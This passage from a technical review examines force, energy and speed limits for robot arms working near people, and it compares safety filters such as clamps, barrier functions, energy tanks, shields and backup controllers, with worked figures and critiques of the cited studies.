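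1 / m_u = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

Here u is the direction of the push, M is the inertia matrix of the arm in its current posture, and J is the Jacobian matrix, which converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point.

Zanella and colleagues calculated this mass for the Franka over a grid of positions 5 centimetres apart. They kept the flange, where a tool attaches, pointing down and tried 20 directions of movement at each position. The table gives the average speed limit for a free body part, then the limits under other assumptions as percentages of that speed. The speed limit for the hand is too high, for the reason given above, but this doesn't affect its percentages.

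| Body part | Free, posture-dependent mass (m/s) | Free, specification's mass | Clamped, posture-dependent mass | Clamped, specification's mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.217 | 70% | 85% | 47% |
| Neck | 1.615 | 84% | 32% | 18% |
| Chest | 1.546 | 57% | 49% | 27% |
| Upper arm and elbow | 1.681 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Hand and fingers | 2.209 | 90% | 26% | 14% |
| Thigh and knee | 1.536 | 56% | 49% | 27% |

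Using the specification's mass lowers the permitted speed only slightly near a hand, because the hand is so much lighter than the robot arm that it largely determines the reduced mass. Near a thigh, which is assigned 75 kg, the robot's mass matters far more, and the permitted speed falls by 44%. Clamping affects the permitted speed more for a hand than for a chest. A chest hardly recoils even when it is free to move, so nearly all of its drop to 49% comes from halving the force limit, while a clamped hand loses both the brief-contact allowance and its ability to move away.

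Benzi and colleagues also find that the specification overestimates the mass in most cases, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be. Zanella and colleagues agree but warn that in some postures the true mass is higher than the specification's, so the speed limit is too high. The averages in the table don't show those postures. A rule based on the posture-dependent mass requires recalculating that mass as the arm moves, and the calculation depends on the direction of a possible collision. A simpler rule could use the largest mass in any posture the arm is allowed to take.

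The measurements by Kirschner and colleagues give another reason for caution, because a more exact mass made the speed limit less safe. For the Franka, the posture-dependent method gave a mass of 2.9 kg instead of the specification's 5.54 kg, which raised the permitted speed for an immovable hand from 0.40 to 0.55 metres per second. The measured forces rose to 347 and 413 newtons, well above the 280-newton limit. The specification's overestimate probably compensates for some of what the formula leaves out, such as the push from the motors. This was one arm in two positions, but it suggests that engineers should not adopt the lighter mass without correcting the rest of the model.

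Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose lowering the effective mass with control software that makes the arm respond to an outside force as if it were lighter. This raises the speed that the formula permits. They tested the software in simulation on a simple three-joint arm and a Franka. On a real arm, the effect would depend on how quickly the sensors and motors respond. In the model, the force on a trapped hand peaks after about 14 milliseconds, so software that responds later than that would not reduce the first peak.

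The speed that an energy cap allows also depends on the effective mass. Mulkana and colleagues capped their arm's energy at 0.30 joules, which allows 0.8 metres per second if its effective mass is 0.93 kg, as they assume. By the formula, that speed would put about 133 newtons on a free hand and 212 on one resting on a table. If the effective mass were actually 5.545 kg, the same speed would produce about 160 and 515 newtons, and the arm's energy would exceed the cap.

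### Contact area, sharp tools and padding

The next table shows how much the pressure limit lowers the permitted speed when the contact area is small. It uses the slow pressure limit of 190 N/cm² for the back of the non-dominant hand. It assumes even pressure and keeps the stiffness at 75 N/mm, although a narrow edge would probably sink in more easily than a broad pad.

| Contact area (cm²) | Allowed force, hand on a table (N) | Speed, hand on a table (m/s) | Speed, free hand (m/s) |
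|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 48 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| 0.74 or more | 140 | 0.22 | 1.39 |

A screwdriver blade one millimetre thick and ten wide has an area of 0.1 cm². If a learned controller picks one up, the speed limit near a resting hand falls from 0.22 to about 0.03 metres per second. A rule set for an empty gripper would allow about seven times that limit. The filter therefore needs information about what the gripper is holding, or the rule has to forbid sharp objects. For truly sharp edges, the specification does not support even 0.03 metres per second, because it covers only blunt contact. Kirschner and colleagues report that, under the specification, robots should avoid sharp contact in all cases.

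Above 0.74 cm², a larger contact area no longer raises the permitted speed for this part of the hand. When Zanella and colleagues scale the allowed force with the area, they treat the force limits as pressure limits multiplied by a nominal 1 cm². According to DGUV's notes, the force limits have a separate source and purpose from the pressure limits. They come from a review of 180 sources on the onset of minor injury and are meant to protect deep tissue. DGUV adds that the contact must not knock the operator over, but its table has no separate limit for that.

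Padding helps by spreading the force over a larger area and adding a second spring in series with the flesh. A 7-millimetre pad used on measuring devices has a stiffness of about 130 newtons per millimetre. A similar pad on the gripper would lower the combined stiffness at the hand from 75 to 48 newtons per millimetre. The speed limit for a trapped hand would rise by a quarter, to 0.27 metres per second.

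### What the spring model leaves out

Flesh usually gives easily at first and then stiffens, so a single value of k cannot describe it fully. If k matches the stiffer part of the response, flesh can store more energy than the formula assumes, and the speed limit is cautious. If k is an average over the whole dent, flesh stores less energy than the formula assumes, and the speed limit is too high.

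German accident insurers have tried to correct this. Behrens and Zimmermann, in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, used volunteer tests to work out how force rises as tissue deforms. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), from the insurers' research institute, represents the response at 24 body locations with two slopes instead of one. It calculates the energy E that the tissue absorbs between the force at which the robot detects contact, F_D, and the maximum permitted force. It then finds the reading at which a measuring device of stiffness k would have absorbed the same energy:

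F_new = √(F_D² + 2 × k × E)

In IFA's example, the robot detects contact at 50 N and the tester uses a padded device with a 75 N/mm spring. The limits for the back of the hand are then 250 N and 205 N/cm². These limits account for the shape of the tissue response, but IFA says the table does not account for how the robot's control system behaves, and recommends at least one measurement with a stiff device and one with a soft one.

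The model also allows only one point of contact. A robot arm might trap a wrist against the edge of a table while its gripper hits the fingers, and a single mass and spring cannot represent how the two contacts share the load. Zanella and colleagues call for models that include the linked parts of both the body and the robot. They describe an earlier controller that accounts for every combination of robot link and body region that might collide. This helps when nobody knows which link will hit which body part, but simultaneous contacts would still need a model that includes them together.

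A speed limit limits only the energy the arm brings to the collision. An arm moving at 0.05 metres per second is below every limit in the face and hand examples, but if its motors keep pushing, the force on a trapped hand can rise to the most they can deliver. DGUV therefore says robots working in this mode should normally monitor force or torque as well as speed. A force limit caps how hard the arm can press, and the speed limit gives it time to stop after it detects contact.

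Even with both limits in place, the specification sets no limit on how long the pressing may last. A steady 139 newtons on a hand is allowed whether it lasts one second or ten minutes. Zanella and colleagues note that when people carry or assemble parts together with a robot, sustained or repeated loads could strain muscles and joints, and that existing standards do not address such injuries. DGUV requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes, which helps if the person can reach it. A fixed rule could also cap the duration of contact, but the pain tests behind the current limits stopped at the onset of pain, so they give little basis for choosing a number.

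## Holding a learned controller to the limit while it runs

A speed limit protects a hand only if some component checks every command against the limit and acts in time. The simplest such component is a clamp, which reduces any commanded speed that is over the limit without changing the direction of motion.

A speed clamp can work as designed and still let a robot exceed the force limits. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) describe a reduced-speed mode in the final draft of the revised ISO 10218-2, which treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. They object that heavy robots break the force limits at that speed. By the spring formula, even the 5.5 kg research arm would press a hand against a table with about 161 newtons, above the limit of 140.

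### ContactRL: gentle training, then a clamp

Mulkana and colleagues combined a clamp with a policy that had already learned to touch people gently. The policy receives the gripper's position and velocity and the hand's position, and outputs a small displacement. It learned in a simulator that models the hand as a flat plate weighing 0.5 kg. The team took 50 newtons as the threshold for discomfort.

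They varied the reward to see what made the contact gentle. A policy rewarded only for reaching the hand exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of simulated runs. Adding a term that rewards gentle contact and penalises excess force cut this to 13% without slowing the task. Doubling the weight of that term made the arm too cautious. The full reward keeps the doubled weight but adds a penalty for abrupt changes between steps and a term that favours large steps only while the gripper is far from the hand. With the full reward, 0.2% of runs exceeded the limit, and the median peak force was below 10 newtons.

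ContactRL succeeded in about 87% of runs, compared with 56% for SAC-Lagrangian and 33% for Constrained Policy Optimization, two established methods for training under constraints. SAC-Lagrangian matched ContactRL's violation rate, so ContactRL's advantage over it is its higher success rate.

When the researchers added random variation to the simulated actions, the policy alone still produced occasional bursts of speed late in the approach. So on the real arm, a UR3e with a two-finger gripper, they smoothed the commands and then clamped them to the 0.30-joule energy cap. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the measured force on the palm stayed below 10 newtons.

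Some of the paper's figures disagree with each other. The success rate is 87.7% in the abstract and 87.17% in the results table. The table lists one violation for ContactRL, which in 1,000 episodes would be 0.1% rather than 0.2%, and seven for Constrained Policy Optimization, which would be 0.7% rather than the stated 2.41%. The statistical tests on the handovers use degrees of freedom for eight people, not twelve. The reward formula adds the term for abrupt changes, which would encourage them, although the text describes a penalty. These discrepancies don't overturn the large drop from 52%, but they make the final 0.2% less certain.

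### Does the energy cap keep the force under 50 newtons?

Mulkana and colleagues claim that the cap limits contact force, because force depends on how quickly momentum changes. The cap limits the gripper's momentum to about 0.75 newton-seconds (0.93 kg at 0.80 metres per second), but not how quickly the hand stops it. A soft cushion might stop the gripper in 30 milliseconds, with an average force of 25 newtons. In the standard's tissue model, a hand flat on a table stops it in 5.5 milliseconds, which produces the peak of about 212 newtons given earlier.

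That figure comes from the standard's formula, not from the paper. By the same formula, keeping the force on a trapped hand to 50 newtons would limit the speed to about 0.19 metres per second. The energy budget would be 0.017 joules, roughly an eighteenth of the paper's. For a free hand, the speed limit would be about 0.30 metres per second.

The guarantee would fail even with a better estimate of the arm's mass. When a hand cannot move, all of the energy E goes into the tissue, and the peak force is √(2kE) whatever the mass. With k at 75,000 newtons per metre and E at 0.30 joules, that is 212 newtons. The assumed mass of 0.93 kg is probably also too low, in which case the arm can exceed even its energy cap. Under the specification's rule for estimating mass, that figure would imply moving parts of less than 1.9 kg, which is implausibly light for an arm of this kind.

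The measured forces were nevertheless low, most likely because the gripper was moving much more slowly than the cap allowed when it reached the hand. With the mass used in the paper, 10 newtons on a free hand corresponds to about 0.06 metres per second. The policy had learned to take small steps near the hand, and its median peak force in simulation was already below 10 newtons without the clamp. The participants also helped. The researchers told them to be cautious, and some adjusted their hands to complete the pickup.

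The sensor may also have missed the sharpest peaks. It took a reading every 4 milliseconds, while the model's impact on a free hand lasts only about 7 milliseconds. It also sat between the arm and the gripper, so it did not measure the part of a brief impact's force that slowed the gripper. Both problems matter less for slow pressing, which was probably the more common contact.

Mulkana and colleagues ran no handovers without the clamp and do not report the speeds at contact. The trials are good evidence that the trained policy was gentle with cooperative people, but they show little about the clamp, which may rarely have acted. They also do not test the case where the guarantee fails by the widest margin, when an arm moving at the full permitted speed pins a hand against a surface.

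In the published algorithm, the clamp compares only the commanded speed with the limit. The algorithm also reads the gripper's actual speed but does not use it in the clamp, so the clamp does not correct the arm if it overshoots its command. A more robust version would check both speeds and brake when the measured one is too high.

### Control barrier functions

A clamp acts only once a command is over the limit. A control barrier function makes the robot ease off as it approaches the limit. It is a function of the robot's state, h, that is non-negative whenever the state is safe. For an energy cap,

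h = E_max − ½ × m × v²

so h is the energy still available before the arm reaches the cap. The filter requires that h shrink no faster than a fixed multiple of its current value. For an arm that speeds up in a straight line with acceleration a, this means

m × v × a ≤ α × h

The left side is the rate at which the arm gains kinetic energy, and α is a constant that the engineer chooses. Suppose α is 10 per second and the arm has the mass and energy cap from ContactRL. The filter always allows braking, but it limits acceleration to 1.1 metres per second squared at 0.70 metres per second, to 0.13 at 0.79, and to zero at the cap.

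The controller's proposed command usually has several components, such as one for each joint. The filter chooses the command closest to the proposal that satisfies the condition. This is a small quadratic program, which a computer can solve in every control cycle. If the proposal already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, with a single condition like this one, the filter subtracts just enough acceleration along the direction of travel to satisfy it. With many conditions, such as one for each nearby body part, it needs a numerical solver.

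Mulkana and colleagues call their filter an energy-based control barrier function and state this kind of condition. They then reduce the optimisation to a closed form that scales down any velocity above the limit. The published algorithm has no α and does not ease off gradually, so in practice it is the same as the clamp.

A barrier function relies on accurate equations of motion, and those equations change at contact. Zhang and colleagues explain that a robot switches abruptly between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding, and that a single smooth function often stops being valid at these transitions. Force limits are also difficult to enforce because a command affects force with a delay. It changes the arm's acceleration, then its speed, and only then how far the tissue compresses and how hard it pushes back. By the time the force is close to its limit, the arm may already be moving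 too fast to keep the force below it.

In the spring model, an engineer can avoid this problem by capping the sum of the arm's kinetic energy and the energy already stored in the tissue. For a trapped hand with a 140-newton limit, the sum must stay under 0.13 joules. The filter then responds to the coming peak force rather than the present force. But this requires the tissue's stiffness and how deeply the gripper has pressed in, which a real robot can only estimate.

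### Energy tanks

An energy tank is software that tracks and limits how much work the controller can do. The engineer fills the tank at the start, each push the controller commands uses some of the stored energy, and an empty tank blocks further pushes. Engineers developed these tanks to make robots passive, which roughly means that a robot cannot keep adding energy to whatever it touches. A passive robot stays stable in contact with any passive object, even one its designers know nothing about.

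*Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) limits learned policies on a Franka arm with an energy tank, a budget of energy that the policy's commands can spend. A hundred times a second, the controller calculates the power of the proposed command by multiplying its force by the arm's speed. It then multiplies the command by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that keeps the power below a maximum and the energy spent in that cycle within what is left in the tank.

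For example, if the maximum is 5 watts and the command is for 10 watts, the factor is 0.5 when the tank is full. When only 0.02 joules are left, the command would use 0.1 joules in one hundredth of a second, so the factor falls to 0.2 and the tank is then empty.

The researchers tested this on boxes and a rough plastic maze rather than on people. In the maze, they compared two policies under the same power limit. One planned a smooth path and adjusted it, while the other chose a new velocity at each step. The smooth policy succeeded in 89% of runs and the step-by-step policy in 60%. The tank intervened often under the step-by-step policy and made the robot's motion hesitant, so the quality of the filtered motion depended heavily on the policy's original commands.

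Measured power exceeded the limit 2.3% of the time with the smooth policy and 3.1% with the other, although Huang, Gong and colleagues write that the tank "reliably enforces the power budget". The excess probably occurs because the equations limit the power of the commanded force, whereas the measurement includes all forces at the wrist. An arm that runs into a rough wall can exert more force than its controller commanded.

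The equations have another weakness near people. Power in either direction drains the tank, which never refills, so pulling away from a hand uses as much of the tank's energy as pushing towards it. When the tank is empty, the commanded force is zero. This removes the push but also the damping that would have slowed the arm, because the damping is part of the same command. An arm already moving may then coast into the person. A tank used near people therefore needs a separate brake and an energy reserve for retreating.

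The tank's starting energy matters most. Zanella and colleagues warn that a tank has no effect until it runs out, and that engineers often mistake passivity for safety. A tank with 10 joules in it would make the robot passive but let every ordinary command through, including one that drives the arm into a trapped hand that can take only 0.13 joules. Starting with 0.13 joules would protect the hand, but the tank might run out before the task was done. If lifting draws on the tank, raising a one-kilogram part by 1.3 centimetres would empty it. Designs that refill the tank with energy the robot loses to damping need a more careful calculation, because the controller can use more than the starting amount.

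How fast the energy is released also matters. One joule delivered over a second is 1 watt, but delivered over ten milliseconds it is 100 watts, which is enough for a sudden jerk. Zanella and colleagues therefore favour limiting power as well as energy. They also describe tanks that adjust the energy limit to the part of the body that is nearest.

### Shields that keep a stop in reserve

The methods described so far check the present command or the energy it uses. A shield looks ahead and permits a move only if the robot could still stop safely afterward. Jakob Thumm and Matthias Althoff presented an early version in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), and Thumm and colleagues later extended it as SARA shield.

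In each control cycle, the shield takes the next short piece of the policy's planned motion and adds a complete braking manoeuvre along the same path. It then calculates everywhere the robot and each part of the person's body could reach in that time. For the person, it starts from the measured position and allows for any body part approaching at up to 1.6 metres per second. If braking takes a tenth of a second, the region around each hand grows by 16 centimetres.

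The 2022 version forbids any overlap between the two regions until the robot has stopped. If the check succeeds, the robot makes the next piece of the move. If it fails, the robot performs the braking manoeuvre it verified in the previous cycle. A robot that starts at rest therefore always has a verified stop available, whatever the policy proposes next. The shield runs more often than the policy makes decisions, so it can let most of a move go ahead and stop only the unsafe part.

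SARA shield also allows contact, as long as the robot's kinetic energy is below a limit for that body part. The limit is lower when the body part could become trapped. Thumm and colleagues report that, in their experiments, the shield kept the energy at contact below injury thresholds and let the robot work significantly faster than earlier methods.

The proof assumes that the measurement of the person's position has a known maximum error and delay, and that the arm follows its planned path within a known tolerance. The team tracked the person with a motion-tracking system, which few workplaces have. They also assume that the person does not actively move into a harmful contact, so the energy check counts only the robot's speed. The proof therefore does not cover a worker who reaches quickly towards the arm and adds to the speed of the collision. The shield also does not limit sustained pressing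 after the first impact, and Thumm and colleagues say this requires a separate reaction to contact.

This approach works only if the machine can stop an action partway through. A robot arm can brake in the middle of a reach, but an electroshock weapon that has fired at a person at the top of a stair cannot stop the fall, so a shield built on this principle would have to block the discharge.

### Switching to a backup controller

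In the Simplex architecture, described earlier, a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller when the learned one gets close to danger. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software on running systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* says the purpose is to restrict the learned controller's authority, without having to verify the controller itself.

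The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Engineers therefore calculate the backup's region of attraction, the set of states from which it is certain to bring the machine to safety. If a stationary hand is 10 centimetres ahead of an arm, a backup that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop the arm in time from any speed up to 1.0 metre per second. If the switch takes 20 milliseconds to take effect, the highest safe speed drops to 0.90 metres per second. If the engineers can prove a deceleration of only 3 metres per second squared, it is 0.77 metres per second even without the delay.

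That last figure shows how Simplex can hold a learned controller below speeds that would have been safe, because nobody could prove they were. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with several backup controllers for a mobile robot. While the robot runs, the system works out which states are safe in the current conditions and can switch between backups during a recovery. It kept the robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by copying demonstrations. The task was following a path, so the result does not directly cover contact with a person.

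A backup is also no use if it ends in a dangerous state, such as an arm stopped while pressing on a hand. An abrupt stop can also make a humanoid fall.

### Training the cap into the policy

*GentleHumanoid* describes the opposite approach, in which the policy is trained to limit its force and no component checks the force while the robot runs. Training uses a simple model of how a gentle robot would move. In the model, virtual springs pull the robot's hands, elbows and shoulders towards the target posture, and any spring force above the current threshold, which varies between 5 and 15 newtons, is scaled down. The policy earns rewards for moving as the model does and receives a penalty when its force is more than 10 newtons over the threshold. The designers allowed this margin because they did not want the robot to become too timid.

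On a Unitree G1 humanoid, the researchers pushed and pulled at the wrist with a force gauge. With the threshold at 10 newtons, they report an effective range of 5 to 15 newtons across arm postures. Under two comparison policies without this training, moving the arm took peak forces of about 25 and 51 newtons. They also measured the forces when the robot hugged a mannequin, which stayed moderate even when the mannequin stood out of line with the robot. At a threshold of 5 newtons, the robot held a balloon without crushing it, while under both comparison policies it squeezed until it lost its balance and dropped the balloon.

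The training made the robot softer but did not produce a hard limit. The paper reports overshoots of 1 to 3 newtons, and the upper end of the range it gives is 5 newtons above the setting. The trained policy receives no force measurement when it runs. It outputs target positions that simple joint controllers follow, so nothing intervenes if the force is too high. The threshold also applies separately to each hand, elbow and shoulder, so a hug can press on a person in six places at once, with the full threshold allowed at each.

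At these force levels, the overshoots are small compared with the distance to the pain limits. For example, Behrens and Pliske recommend a limit of 90 newtons for slow pressing on the breastbone. The greater danger is a situation unlike those in training, where nobody knows how large the overshoot would be. A force or torque limit outside the policy could be set well above the trained threshold, so that it acts only in such situations. The robot would still move smoothly in ordinary use, and its force would have an upper bound.

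Developers can also train with the filter switched on. Huang, Gong and colleagues kept their tank active during training and penalised the policy for exceeding the power limit. Zanella and colleagues describe another controller that learned to stay within its energy limit this way. The policy then relies less on the filter, which stays on for cases that training missed.

### Corrections that come too late or too hard

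A filter can fail even when its rule is right, because a robot cannot change its speed instantly. Suppose the research arm is moving at 1.39 metres per second, the calculated limit for a free hand, when a worker puts a hand down on the table in front of it. The limit drops to 0.22 metres per second. An arm that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 0.23 seconds and about 19 centimetres to slow down that much, and until then it breaks the rule whatever the filter commands.

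In a barrier-function filter, the optimisation then has no solution. Engineers can let it choose the smallest possible violation, but the limit is then no longer guaranteed. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend building safety into the policy early, so that it seldom drives the robot to the limit. For uncertain situations, they suggest that the robot cautiously estimate how close each action would come to the limit, act only if the estimate leaves some margin, and otherwise use its fallback. The engineer chooses how often the true margin may be smaller than the estimate. One time in twenty is far too often if the estimate is the only protection for a hand.

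Interventions can also be unpleasant or dangerous in themselves. If the policy keeps driving the robot towards the limit and the filter keeps correcting it, the robot may switch rapidly between their commands, which engineers call chattering. Jäger and colleagues describe this as a drawback of safety filters. Zanella and colleagues report the same problem with energy tanks that switch on and off. They describe a tank that changes more gradually and avoids the switching, but it cannot hold strict upper limits on energy and power at the same time.

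Smoothing reduces jerks but adds delay. In ContactRL, the smoothing stage takes about 6 milliseconds to pass on most of a sudden change. This delays the policy's commands to slow down, but it doesn't delay the clamp, which comes after the smoothing.

Researchers can also blame the filter for faults it did not cause. On the ContactRL arm, only half of 30 reaching trials ended within a centimetre of the target, and Mulkana and colleagues attribute this partly to the energy limit suppressing small corrections. But the clamp acts only above 0.80 metres per second, so it should not affect slow movements near a target. They also mention differences between the simulator and the real arm, which are a more convincing explanation.

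Delay matters most when a robot reacts only after contact. At one metre per second, an arm travels 2 centimetres in 20 milliseconds. By then, the force on a hand has peaked in the standard's model, whether the hand is free or trapped. Thumm and colleagues note that a robot that stops after detecting a collision reacts too slowly to reduce the first peak by much. Detection is still useful for ending the pressing that follows.

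### Hardware that fails separately

A filter in the same program as the policy can fail along with it. Mulkana and colleagues describe theirs as a lightweight wrapper between the policy and the robot's driver software, and they mention no safety-rated hardware. If the computer running both froze, nothing would be left to check the last command. The mathematical proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the filter is running.

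For this reason, machine builders put safety functions on separate controllers that monitor themselves and can cut or brake the motors directly. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, rates the reliability of such a function on a scale of performance levels from a to e, with e the highest. At level d, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour is between one in ten million and one in a million. At level e, both bounds are ten times lower.

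These rates add up across a fleet. A thousand robots that each run for 2,000 hours a year total two million hours. At the weak end of level d, that means about two dangerous failures a year, each of which leaves a robot without its safety function until someone notices or the robot stops itself. A failure hurts someone only if the policy also acts unsafely while a person is within reach.

Even if each of ContactRL's 360 handovers had lasted a full minute, they would amount to six hours of operation, which is too little to support any claim on this scale. Evidence for a performance level comes instead from the circuit's design, the known failure rates of its parts and the share of faults it detects.

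Duplicating the filter does not always help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of software can share the same fault, and that this is common with learned components. If two copies of an image model both misclassify a gloved hand as a tool, comparing their outputs does not reveal the error. A second channel that uses a different method or sensor, such as a pressure mat or a laser scanner, is less likely to make the same error at the same time.

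A filter is easier to move to separate hardware if its inputs are easy to measure reliably. A speed clamp needs only the positions of the robot's joints over time, which a small safety controller can read and check. An energy tank also needs reliable force measurements. SARA shield needs the person's position, and if a learned model supplies it, the safety function is only as reliable as that model. The performance level of the electronics does not cover how reliably the model recognises a hand in a camera image.

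A practical default for the safety controller is the lowest speed limit. The controller raises the limit only while a separate sensor confirms that nobody is close enough to be hit or trapped, and lowers it again as soon as the signal is missing or doubtful. A frozen computer or a blocked camera then slows the robot instead of leaving it moving fast near people, as long as the limit drops early enough for the arm to brake.

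## Telling which limit applies from the target's situation

Under the spring model, an arm may approach a free hand about six times as fast as a hand lying on a table. A filter that uses both limits needs input on whether the hand is free or on the table, which usually comes from a camera and a trained vision model. If the vision model labels a hand on the table as free, the filter applies the wrong limit even if its arithmetic is correct. Similarly, a rule against shocking a person on a stair permits the shock if the vision model labels the stair as floor.

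People can check a fixed rule separately from the learned controller, but a rule that depends on the person's situation keeps that advantage only if its inputs are reliable. If a vision model supplies those inputs, retraining it can change how fast the robot moves near people even though the rule stays the same.

### The cost of not knowing and the cost of being wrong

A robot that lacks this information can assume the worst, but it then has to move much more slowly. Zanella and colleagues calculate that the Franka arm's speed limit averages 2.209 metres per second near a hand that is known to be free. If the arm cannot tell a hand from a face, it has to treat every contact as a possible blow to the face, and the limit falls to 0.15 metres per second, or 7% of the free-hand limit. If the body part might also be trapped, the limit falls to 0.10 metres per second, or 5%. At that speed the arm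 takes five seconds to cross half a metre, compared with less than a quarter of a second at the free-hand limit.

Near the chest, 10% of the informed speed remains without clamping and 6% with it. For the lower legs, the figures are 18% and 12%. (The caption of the table calls these percentages reductions, but they are the shares that remain.)

The 7% slightly overstates how much speed a robot loses by not knowing the body part, because the worst-case speeds also use the specification's heavier estimate of the robot's mass. The face assumption alone would leave about 10%. Correcting the informed hand speed to about 1.55 metres per second changes the published 7% and 5% to about 10% and 7%. A robot without perception still loses roughly nine-tenths of its speed near a hand.

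A wrong reading can injure someone if it lets the arm move too fast, while the opposite mistake only slows the arm down. If the vision model classifies a hand as free when it is flat on the table, the arm moves at 1.39 metres per second, and the force in the spring model peaks at about 900 newtons. That is about 6.4 times the 140-newton limit for slow pressing. If the vision model classifies a face as a hand, the force reaches about 600 newtons even when the face is free to move, which is more than nine times the limit of 65 newtons.

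A fallback can also cause harm if the robot misreads the situation. After a contact, some robots use forces estimated from their own joints to classify it as a collision or a clamping, and they react differently to each. *Quantifying Uncertainties of Contact Classifications in a Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023) describes this risk in a parallel robot, in which several jointed legs move one platform. The robot retracts from a collision, but opens the leg to release a trapped body part. If it confuses the two, retracting can close the leg further on a trapped person, and opening the leg after a collision can push it against the person.

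In *SafePR* (2025), a neural network for this task recognised 80% of clampings and 85% of collisions in a robot configuration absent from its training data. Only some of its errors on clampings would have raised the force.

### A strict default, relaxed on evidence

Since the dangerous mistake is to assume too much freedom, a filter can start from the strict limit and relax it only when something rules the danger out. SARA shield, the system by Thumm and colleagues that keeps a verified stop in reserve, does this for clamping. It counts a possible contact as clamped unless it can show otherwise, and any one of three findings is enough:

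- The body part cannot reach a surface within the time that the shield looks ahead.
- The gap between the robot and the surface stays wider than the body part. The shield uses the 95th percentile of human body measurements for this.
- Every point on that part of the robot is moving away from the surface.

The shield makes similar checks for body parts that could be caught between two parts of the robot. It also adds together the thicknesses of body parts that might be touching, because a gap that is safe for one hand can trap two stacked hands.

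The gap check depends much less on perception than the other checks do, because it uses the robot's own position and a map of the surfaces. A gripper that stays well above the table cannot trap a hand there, even if the camera data is wrong. But the map has to be complete. If someone puts a toolbox on the table after the engineers have drawn the map, the gripper could trap a hand on top of the toolbox without the shield counting it as trapped.

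To measure how much faster an arm can move with this information, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary arm. They then simulated the arm moving around those people under different safety methods. They defined efficiency as the share of the path that the arm covered, compared with an arm that ignored people.

| Method | What the system has to know | Efficiency with a blunt tool |
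|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | Whether someone is near | 6.8% |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | Nothing | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact is possible | Position of each body part | 59.2% |
| Stay below 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | Whether someone is near | 64.5% |
| Limit energy and treat every contact as clamped | Position of each body part | 82.3% |
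| Limit energy and rule out clamping where possible | Position of each body part and a map of surfaces | 92.6% |

On a real arm, the full method reached 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for the last-moment stop, so its advantage was not limited to simulation. The 10-point gain from ruling out clamping is less certain because the paper lists the same energy limits for free and clamped contact with a blunt tool, which makes a gain with such tools hard to explain.

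For an edged tool, the limit is 0.375 joules for a free hand and 0.02 joules for a trapped one. A system that misclassifies a trapped hand as free would allow nearly nineteen times the permitted energy.

Thumm and colleagues also pressed the arm onto a force-measuring device, using four tool shapes and the settings for five body parts. No reading exceeded its limit. However, they entered the position of the body part by hand, so the test shows that the shield applies the right limit when it has the right information, but not how often a camera would supply that information.

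The zone methods need much simpler sensors. A light curtain or laser scanner detects only that something has entered an area, and manufacturers sell both with certified performance levels. These tasks kept people close to the arm, so stopping it whenever anyone was in the zone made it almost useless. Slowing the arm in the zone worked much better, but the limit of 0.25 metres per second can still be too fast for a heavy arm or a sharp tool. A zone sensor can justify full speed when nobody is near, but it cannot detect whether a hand is free to move, so the strict limit has to apply once someone comes within reach.

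### Limits that follow the nearest body part

A filter can switch its limit according to the nearest body part, a middle option between using a single limit and checking every body part. Zanella and colleagues report that *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* takes this approach. In that paper, Benzi and colleagues tested an energy tank in simulation. The tank also counts energy that a person adds by pushing the arm, so a push cannot take the arm over its limit undetected.

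It would be safer for a robot arm to use the lowest limit among all the body parts it could reach before it slows down than to use the limit for the nearest part, which isn't always the one most at risk. When a worker leans over a bench, for example, a hand may be 10 centimetres from the gripper and the face 15. Under the blunt-tool limits that Thumm and colleagues use, the arm may carry 0.49 joules towards the hand but only 0.11 towards the face. If the arm is moving at the hand limit and the worker pulls the hand away, the arm must lose more than three-quarters of its energy within the next few centimetres. SARA shield comes close to using the lowest limit by checking each part of the robot against each body part.

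The arm also has to handle uncertain detections. If a vision model gives a 60% chance that an object is a hand and a 40% chance that it is a chin, a filter that follows the most likely label will apply the hand limit to a chin four times in ten. Keeping the chin limit until the model has ruled out a chin avoids that error but slows the arm.

### Margins with a known error rate

Pagliarani and colleagues propose a more general way to handle uncertainty. They define the safety margin as 1 minus the ratio of the contact force to the limit, so it is positive only when the force is below the limit. The robot acts only if a cautious lower bound on this margin is above zero. Engineers use validation trials to calibrate the bound to a chosen error rate.

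Suppose the research arm is moving at 0.5 metres per second towards a hand. If the hand is free, the force is about 100 newtons against a limit of 280, and the margin is 0.64. If the hand is on the table, the force is about 320 newtons against a limit of 140, and the margin is −1.3. With a chosen error rate of 5%, an estimated 10% chance that the hand is trapped makes the bound negative, and the robot uses its fallback. At an estimated 3%, the bound is positive and the robot proceeds, even though the force would be more than twice the limit if the hand were trapped, because the bound controls how often the force exceeds the limit but not by how much.

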